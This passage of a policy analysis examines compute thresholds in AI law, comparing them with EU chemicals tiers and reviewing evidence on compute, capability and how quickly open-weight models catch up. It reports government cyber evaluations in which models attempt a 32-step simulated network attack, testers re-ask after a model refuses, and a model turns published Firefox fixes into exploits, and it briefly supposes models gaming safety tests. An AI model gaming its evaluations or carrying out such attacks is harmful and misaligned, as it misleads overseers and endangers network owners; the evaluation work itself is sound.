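Only the first two would ban runs below the American frontier threshold of 10^26 operations. The strictest would also forbid more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model, and would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Two ordinary servers hold 16. A well-funded university group could reach the monitoring level of 10^22 operations by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 1.2 trillion tokens.

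The strict limits have a different purpose from the American statutes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains the reasoning behind a regime based on the Scher agreement. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, and he wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development. He argues that a model that can't cause a catastrophe itself may still be too dangerous if it can speed up AI research, because it could help build a successor capable of causing one.

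Barnett would apply the limit to training because training is easier to police than use. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a user can run the result on a handful. A country also could not prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about one to four years. A limit therefore has to start low or keep falling, and Barnett would also restrict some AI research to slow these improvements.

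Low compute limits are much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s, which have conspicuous cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. At 40% of their top speed, those 100 chips would complete a run of 10^24 operations in about ten months. A run of 10^27 would take 10,000 chips about eight years, so anyone who wanted to finish sooner would need a data centre large enough to see from space. Inspectors could partly make up for this by tracking chips from the factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips already sold have no known owner.

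Barnett concedes that such a regime is less useful to governments that accept lower assurance, such as those relying on liability or company reports. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, compute alone is also too crude to justify a ban, and the strictest limit would forbid thousands of harmless models to prevent a few dangerous ones. That limit makes sense only to someone who thinks the worst outcome is quite likely and irreversible.

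### Tonnage and hazard in chemicals law

European chemicals law combines a scale of duties with a list of special hazards. Under the REACH regulation of 2006, a company's duties for each substance depend on how much of it the company makes or imports each year.

| Amount in a year | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Under 1 tonne | No registration |
| 1 to 10 tonnes | Register basic data on the substance's properties |
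| 10 to 100 tonnes | Also run more tests and write a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Also provide longer-term studies of effects on health and the environment |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | Provide the fullest set of studies |
| Any amount of a substance on the authorisation list | Stop using it after a set date unless the Commission authorises that use |

Under REACH, a factory that uses 50 kilograms of an ordinary solvent does not have to register it. If the solvent is on the authorisation list, perhaps because it causes cancer, the factory needs permission to use that same amount. REACH also restricts some substances whatever the amount.

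Tonnage mostly indicates how much of a substance could reach people (exposure), while the list deals with how harmful it is (hazard). The number of users or downloads would be a closer equivalent to tonnage than training compute, which AI law uses as a rough sign of hazard. A faithful copy of REACH would increase a developer's duties as more people used its model, and would control a listed model even if it had no users yet.

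### What an AI list would contain

Some entries on an AI list could name training data, such as records linking changes in a virus to how easily it spreads. Others could name functions, such as designing toxins or breaking into computers without human help. A third kind could name abilities that testers have found in a model, whatever its developer built it for.

Each sort of entry would miss something. Entries about data could apply early, because a developer knows its training data before training starts. Biologists have already proposed something similar. Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe an appeal by more than 100 researchers for tiered access to biological data, and a later proposal to control only a narrow set of high-risk datasets. But the Evo 2 experiment suggests that withholding data is not enough. Entries about function would have missed MegaSyn, whose makers built it to find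 medicines. Entries about abilities would cover both Evo 2 and MegaSyn, but only after somebody had tested them.

The list would also need a body to maintain it and add to it. Under REACH, a national government or the European Chemicals Agency proposes a substance, experts from the member states examine the evidence, and the Commission decides whether its use needs authorisation. This can take years, which would be too slow for AI unless the body could make provisional entries. In Europe, the AI Office could maintain the list with the scientific panel that already advises it. Another option is to use the EU's existing list of goods that need an export licence because they have military uses. Qureshi and colleagues note that it covers some biotechnology but no biological AI models. However, export controls would not address misuse within the EU.

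A chemical also stays the same after it goes on a list, whereas users can retrain a listed model until it no longer fits its entry, or an unlisted model until it fits one. Entries would therefore have to cover altered versions. Publishing the entries might show attackers where to look, as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared about a list of secrets worth protecting. This is less of a concern for broad categories of biological data, because governments already publish lists of dangerous pathogens for laboratories and exporters.

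### Who would bear the cost

Duties on lower tiers would affect people who can least afford lawyers. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that academic organisations helped develop 85% of the biological models whose developers they could classify, while companies helped develop 38%. Many of these models are free to download. Ruiz Serra and colleagues also warn that strict access controls could shut out researchers in poorer institutions and countries.

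Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as a typical way to reduce the risk of misuse, but developers can't restrict access to a model once they have published its weights. If an assessment found a serious danger, an open-weight developer would have to withhold the model or remove the dangerous ability before release. That could end a project whose whole purpose was to let other scientists build on the model.

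Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the Act exempts academic research. The exemption would reduce the burden, but it could also exclude much of the field she is worried about. REACH also has a research exemption, for small quantities of chemicals that scientists use under controlled conditions. A model that a university publishes online is no longer under controlled conditions. A better rule would exempt research inside the laboratory and apply the duty when the model is published.

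The duty could also cost most developers little. Suppose scientists publish 200 biological models a year, and each team spends $1,000 answering questions about its data and the model's functions. If ten models need a full assessment at $100,000 each, the total is $1.2 million. Assessing all 200 would cost $20 million. A public body could pay for the ten assessments, so that small teams could answer the questions honestly without risking a bill they can't afford.

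## Whether training compute predicts dangerous capability

A list of hazards could supplement a compute threshold, but the American tiers for general-purpose models still start from training compute. A compute threshold can identify dangerous models only if models trained with more compute have greater general ability, and if models with greater general ability are also better at dangerous tasks, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a pathogen. Researchers have measured the relation between compute and general ability fairly well for models released up to early 2025, but they know much less about how general ability relates to danger.

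### How closely compute tracks general ability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of the variation in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, came from training compute, release date, developer, and everything else about the individual model.

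Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models but accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best ones. Its share was higher at the frontier because compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, which far outweighed every other difference. Two ordinary models, by contrast, may have similar compute but very different training data and methods.

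The researchers' formula shows what a given amount of compute buys. If y is the score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is training compute, then

ln(y / (1 − y)) = 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + terms for date, developer and model.

Ten times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%. Company B, which used 1.2 times as much compute as Company A in the example at the start, would score about 51.6% if Company A scored 50%.

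Other differences can easily outweigh a gap of that size. Mertens and colleagues found that, among a single developer's models, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. By their formula, two models trained by the same company with the same compute in the same period could score 65% and 35%.

The study's compute figures for many large proprietary models are only outside estimates, although the main results hold without them. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the researchers had no data on their inference compute. When they added the ten excluded models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Most leading models now reason this way, so the study describes a kind of model that is now largely absent from the frontier.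 *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) also leaves many of the best performers out of its trend, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody had a compute estimate for them.

Research on algorithms gives some reason to expect compute to keep mattering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the improvement in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older type of neural network with the transformer and found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones.

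*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which training compute limits the gains from better algorithms. Capability equals training compute (T) times algorithm quality (A) until A reaches T, and then stays at T². If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing. Real progress doesn't follow this rule exactly, and the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score has fallen steeply. But if progress works even partly this way, a small training run cannot benefit from every algorithmic improvement that a large one can.

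### Smaller runs that beat larger ones

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to advances in post-training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, most spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods of training models to reason then made post-training far more productive.

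In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. At that ratio, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^25, well below the American threshold. The saving varies with the benchmark, and Epoch AI calls it a rough estimate from limited data.

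Reasoning training can improve a model greatly. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science and 50% on hard competition mathematics, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. Which model is more capable can also depend on the test. OpenAI reported that o1-mini beat the larger, more expensive o1-preview on competition mathematics but knew less about other subjects.

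Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the compute count, but they cited estimates that it could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, post-training would make a model trained with 10^25 operations perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

Because of these savings, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed many of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is under 6 × 10^25 operations if GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, a common outside estimate. The threshold would have caught xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

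That may have been temporary. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI trained a smaller model because it was short of time, and that post-training would soon take up enough of the budget for total compute to grow again. It expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

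*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that pre-training might be reaching its limits as developers ran out of text, and that laws based on scale would stop fitting the technology just as they came into force. That now looks too strong, since very large training runs have continued, but Caputo was right that developers would find other sources of improvement. Globaia describes an investigation by the testing organisation METR, which found that models inside Anthropic were recently improving about twice as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speedup to AI that helps researchers, though with substantial uncertainty.

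Developers can also transfer ability from one model to another through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta used distillation to train the smaller Llama 4 models. The student's compute count is low because it excludes the compute that the same developer, or another one, used to train the teacher.

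Users can make a model more capable after training by giving it tools or letting it make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers once might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly. Ansari presents this as a possibility, not a measurement. He also calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is true if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but a compute threshold can work if training compute is usefully correlated with capability.

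### What counts as training compute

Anyone who sets a threshold also has to decide which operations to count. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. An older, larger model used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to write some of the training text. The developer had also abandoned an earlier pre-training run after 10^25 operations. Training the older model had taken 2 × 10^26.

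| What the regulator counts | Running total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Also reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Also writing the synthetic text | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Also the abandoned attempt | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Also training the older model | 3.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

The American texts clearly count reinforcement learning toward training compute. A recital of the EU AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material made by AI. This can take substantial compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pre-training, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. Models can also write the practice tasks, tools and marking schemes for another model's reinforcement learning, and separate reward models may score its answers. Current rules do not clearly count all of this compute.

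Counting the older model's training compute would account for the source of much of the student's ability. But if the same model wrote text for ten small models, each would be assigned the full 2 × 10^26 operations, and even a weak model that learned from a few pages of that text could end up in the top tier. Dividing the older model's compute among the ten would be arbitrary, because one might have learned far more from it than another.

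Rules for counting training compute also need to cover restarted runs. If a run fails halfway and the developer continues from a saved copy, the earlier operations shaped the final model and should count. If the developer starts again from scratch, the earlier operations did not shape the model directly, but the developer may have learned from the failure how to do the second run better, just as it learns from planned experiments. A count of the final run leaves out most of the computation behind the result. Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

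A model that keeps learning after release has no final training run. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and updates it every week with another 5 × 10^23. The total passes 10^26 with the 21st update, even if that update only adds recent news. Resetting the count at each update would avoid this, but it would let a developer build a much stronger model in small steps.

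The compute behind a merged model is even harder to count. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merges existing open models into one that scores better than any of them. Merging takes very little compute because nobody trains a model from scratch. The essay also objects that AI developers already want to use less compute for the same result, because compute costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. A size threshold for banks, by contrast, works against a bank's usual desire to grow.

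### Why outsiders cannot check the newest models

Outside researchers usually calculate training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Developers of closed frontier models no longer publish enough of this information for either method. None of the closed frontier models released in 2026 has a public compute estimate.

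European law requires a public summary of training data, but the categories are too broad to be useful for estimating training compute. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training text in the highest band, "more than 10 trillion tokens". To reach 10^26 operations, a model would need about 1.7 trillion parameters if trained on 10 trillion tokens, but only about 170 billion if trained on 100 trillion. The summary is consistent with both cases and doesn't give the number of parameters. It also lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data without saying how much they produced.

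The number of chips gives only a rough range of training compute. Suppose OpenAI had used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If they ran for 30 days at 25% of their top speed, they would perform about 6.5 × 10^25 operations. If they ran for 180 days at 50%, they would perform about 7.8 × 10^26, twelve times as many. Newer chips would raise both figures.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI also estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026, so the absence of a larger known run probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in growth. Estimates for earlier models also disagree. Mertens and colleagues use a figure of about 4 × 10^27 for GPT-4.5,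 eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

Missing data can also distort research on whether compute predicts ability. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable models from 2023 had a known compute figure. To find models that may have exceeded 10^25 operations, Epoch AI searched for those that scored as well as models known to have done so, then estimated their compute. This is a sensible way to make a list, but a list chosen partly by scores would be a poor test of whether compute predicts scores.

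This secrecy is less of a problem for a regulator that can demand records from developers and cloud providers. But outsiders cannot tell whether the models trained with more than 10^26 operations are still the most capable ones, and a legislature would need to know that before keeping or moving the threshold.

### From general ability to hacking

High scores on general tests do not guarantee that a model can complete real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its index of general capability, but neither they nor the other four models met the standard it expects of employees. Testers therefore need to have a model attempt a network attack to find out whether it can carry one out.

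The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested advanced models in 2026 on a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the same company, was the first to complete the attack.

The difference in steps completed matters more than it may appear, because an attacker who gets only halfway may gain nothing. Small improvements in reliability also matter more in long attacks. If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and one failure ends the attempt, it completes a 32-step attack in 0.95^32, or about 19%, of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes about 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model may recover from a mistake, but the calculation shows how a modest general improvement can turn a model that usually fails into one that often succeeds. This supports the claim that new dangers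 appear first in the most capable models.

The result is weaker evidence about compute, because Anthropic has not published the training compute of either model and outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from a larger training run. If both exceeded 10^26 operations, the American threshold puts them in the same tier, although only one could complete the attack. A simulated network may also lack staff watching for intruders, whom a real company might have.

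Small open models may be able to do part of this work with suitable software around them. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can test each of the model's suggestions by running the program. If a small model finds a particular flaw in 3% of independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts. A frontier model might need only one or two attempts, but the small model could still be cheaper.

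A fair comparison would give both models the same complete programs, tools and budget. It would also count false alarms, because a model could find every real flaw by reporting one in every file. Showing a small model only the few lines that contain a flaw would prove much less, because finding those lines is a large part of the task. Even a good result would apply only to finding flaws, whereas in a 32-step attack the model also has to act on what it finds, and a hundred failed attempts against a live network could alert its owner.

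### From general ability to biology

An attacker gets fewer chances to try again in biology than in software, because a failed experiment can waste days and materials, while a wrong guess about software may waste a few seconds. Someone also has to do the laboratory work by hand. A model that scores well on written biology questions might therefore give a beginner little practical help.

Hong and co-authors (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people to test whether access to mid-2025 models helped with laboratory work. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

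If the groups had 77 and 76 members, these percentages mean that four people succeeded with the models and five without them. About 13 or 14 people in the model group would have had to succeed for the benefit to be statistically significant. The trial would probably have missed even a true doubling of a beginner's chance of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in 2025, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would matter if many people tried.

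The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may need help with only one difficult step, and it doesn't cover the stronger models of 2026. It did not establish how practical help grows with general ability, so a developer can't use the amount of compute spent on a new model to determine how much the model would help. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with newer models and more people.

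Specialised biological tools are another reason general ability is a poor guide to danger. MegaSyn and Evo 2 both produced worrying designs, although neither could have talked a beginner through planning an experiment. A test of general knowledge would not measure the danger of such models, even if compute predicted the test result perfectly.

### What a filter can tolerate

These exceptions don't rule out compute as the first filter that Heim and Koessler propose. In the earlier example, ten of the 2,000 new models each year are above the threshold. Suppose six of the 2,000 are dangerous, and five of those six are above the threshold. A regulator that tested only the ten models above the threshold would find five dangerous ones, while testing ten chosen at random would find an average of 0.03. Compute would be an excellent filter here, even though half of the models it selected were harmless.

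Compute can't replace the tests. Before testing, the regulator would know only that each of the ten models had an even chance of being dangerous. It would not know which five were dangerous, or whether the danger came from hacking or biology, so it could not choose suitable safeguards. It could not rank the ten by compute either, since Grok 4 had a larger training run than GPT-5 but was not markedly better. The regulator could learn these things from the tests, provided that models and developers did not game them.

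The threshold becomes a worse filter as more of the dangerous models fall below it. If training methods that need less compute moved three of the five dangerous models above the threshold to below it, testing the top ten would find only two of the six dangerous models. Epoch AI still expects new capabilities to appear where developers use the most compute, but warns that the operations regulators count may account for less and less of a model's capability.

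Reasoning training cut the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. A regulator can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level at which it expects danger. If it is worried about models like those once trained with 10^26 operations, it should start looking at about 10^25, the figure that the EU and Anthropic's framework both use. The lower threshold would cover more harmless models, so the first duty it triggers should be a short test rather than a yearly outside audit.

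## How quickly weaker models catch up

A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models at first, but it becomes less accurate as the compute needed for a given ability falls. An ability that only the strongest models have this year may appear next year in a model below the threshold. To estimate how long this takes, researchers mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a service that the developer controls. A legislature needs a slightly different comparison, between models above and below the threshold, since an open-weight model can be above it and a closed one below it. But the lag between closed and open-weight models still shows roughly how soon an ability becomes available in models whose use the developer can't control.

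### The lag for open-weight models

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months.

The average gap in score since January was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. This gap is measured between an open model and the best closed model available at the time. The lag in months is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open model that matches it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a tracker that uses a different index, gives an example. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai,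 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The measured lag between closed and open models depends a good deal on the choice of test. The LessWrong essay *how far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and sets score thresholds on each, usually every 5 percentage points. It measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so. The lag was 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to that kind of test. Part of the difference could also come from outside hosting companies that run open models badly, which would make the lag on private tests look too long.

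The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar discrepancy for one Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer's own results implied that it was about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that are not public, and treated models as students sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

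1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated each model's ability, θ, from all its results, then looked for when American models first reached the same level.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of hacking tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, including the 32-step attack described in the last section, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. AISI concluded that leading open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

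That range understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag. On the 32-step attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out. AISI gives less weight to results on simulated networks because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be shorter.

Open models were also cheaper to attack with. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the attacks, and when DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers asked again.

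The lag for a particular attack depends on how reliably the open model has to succeed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. About three months earlier, AISI had reported a large jump in ability from Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. But the two best closed models in public release completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers also gave models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 managed none.

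Newer figures don't settle whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, put the lag in hacking at 6–7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. AISI found that the lag shrank after 2025, but the LessWrong essay found that it had grown since January 2025.

The latest general figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, as summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Most of the open models he tracks were two to six months behind proprietary models when they came out. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out only 64 days earlier. On 3 December, 93 days after Fable 5.1 came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. The lag is therefore shortest when measured on an open model's release day, and it grows until the next open release.

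### Models that run on one machine

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes Firefox and advocates open models. Mozilla put the overall lag of open models at about 4.4 months. But most people who download the largest open models can't run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup lists at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a common index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Even that single chip can be a data-centre chip with far more memory than a home graphics card.

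Epoch AI's latest listed figure for home computers is from August 2025, when it found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. If that finding still holds and applies to hacking, defenders have about half a year before criminals who can rent servers catch up, and perhaps a year before anyone with a good gaming computer does. Criminals who rent servers are easier for the police to trace, because the rental company has their names and payment details.

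### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose an ability takes C operations to train today and the legal threshold is T. If better methods divide the compute needed by g each year, the ability falls to the threshold after

t = ln(C / T) / ln(g) years.

An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after 2.1 years if g is 3, and after 1.3 years if g is 6. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table applies the formula to an ability that first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.

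| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Time to reach the American threshold (10^26) | Time to reach the EU threshold (10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 3.1 years |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 10 months |

Estimates of g depend on whether they include only better ways to pre-train a model or also reasoning training and distillation. Including reasoning training makes g look much higher over a period when that training brought a roughly tenfold saving, and including distillation also raises g. The value of g may be lower for developers with small training runs, such as universities, because some improvements seem to help large runs most.

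The choice of models can matter even more, as four entries from Epoch AI's data illustrate. Epoch AI rates its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative and those for the other two as likely.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
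| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 less than seven months later, with 86 times less compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that would make g more than 3,000, which is far too high to be a sensible measure of progress. Grok 4 was an inefficient model, since GPT-5 beat it a month later with about an eighth of the compute. Comparing models from a single developer would be fairer. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 took about 4.0 × 10^24 operations and scored 142.2, and by December DeepSeek had gained about 4 points with almost the same compute. That is real progress, but converting it into a value of g requires knowing how many points extra compute would have added.

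Whatever the right value of g, part of the decay has already happened. Both open models in the table used less training compute than even the EU threshold of 10^25, as did two others in Epoch AI's data, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.5 used 58% of the EU threshold and matched Grok 4, which used five times the American threshold. The scores measure general ability, so they don't prove that Kimi K2.5 is dangerous. But if Grok 4's general ability justified a safety test, it is hard to see why Kimi K2.5's would not, especially since nobody can recall an open model after its release.

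### The opposite error

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because developers can afford larger training runs. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many it will cover in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the total compute developers use for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30–40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small runs in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023.

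| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 (American) | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These are running totals, not the number of new models each year. They include models released only where the EU and American rules don't apply, but leave out existing models that another company has modified so much that it becomes responsible for them. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates the number of models may hire too few staff to enforce its rules.

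Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that a fixed threshold eventually covers start-ups, while raising it would miss small models that have caught up with older large ones. The essay cites models with 8 billion parameters that matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks within 18 months. A threshold can also be too broad and too narrow at once. In 2028, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might cover 81 models, most of them unremarkable by then, and still miss an efficient model that can break into a hospital's computer systems.

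Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would cover a median of 14–16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a steady number that a regulator could plan for. But a given ability would fall below this threshold sooner than below a fixed one. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, and g is 3, the threshold rises fivefold each year while the compute needed for the ability falls to a third, so the ratio between them shrinks 15-fold. An ability that initially takes as much compute as the largest run starts ten times above the threshold and drops below it after ln(10)/ln(15) years, or about 10 months. With a fixed threshold, the same drop would take 25 months.

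### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Better methods help leading developers as well as those behind them. Suppose a leading developer can use 10^27 operations to train a model and a smaller one can use 10^25. If efficiency triples, each can build a model that would previously have taken three times as many operations: 3 × 10^27 for the leader and 3 × 10^25 for the smaller developer. The smaller developer can now build more capable models than before, but the leader still has 100 times as much compute to apply the same methods to. Open models can therefore improve very fast while staying a steady few months behind the leading models.

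This supports the claim that new dangers will keep appearing first in the most capable models, but it gives less support for exempting everyone else, because the existence of a better model doesn't usually make a weaker one safer. Hacking is a partial exception, since a software company with the strongest model may find and fix a flaw before an attacker with an older model discovers it.

### What defenders can do with the time

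AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The benefit is easy to calculate. Let D be the number of months defenders need, L the lag, and h the head start they get if they have access to a model before its release. They are exposed for

D − L − h months.

The hospitals in the earlier example needed nine months to replace their software. If weaker models lag by six months, in line with recent measurements for hacking, the hospitals would be exposed for three months. The executive order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days of early access, which would cut the exposure to two months if officials immediately passed on what they found.

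Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, a sign that people were using AI to find flaws at scale. But a disclosed flaw is still dangerous until users install the fix, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received the update. D therefore has to include the time until hospitals install the fix, which may be much longer than the time needed to write it.

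Most of the lag between frontier models and open models doesn't come from a capability tier, because developers of open models would need months to catch up without any law. The law can help people learn about dangerous abilities during that time by making frontier developers look for them early and report them. It can also protect the lag by requiring good security, since a thief who copies a frontier model's parameters almost eliminates it. But neither California's nor New York's law requires anyone to repair hospital software, and if nobody acts on what developers report, hospitals will be just as exposed when open models catch up.

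A tier that only delays the spread of a dangerous ability is coherent if defenders can finish preparing during the delay. This seems achievable for much ordinary software, provided that suppliers get early access and hospitals have the money to update. It is less plausible for biology. If better screening of DNA orders takes five years to set up and weaker models catch up in six months, the delay covers a tenth of the time needed. Legislators would then have to extend duties to weaker models, restrict the open release of models with the dangerous ability, or accept the risk.

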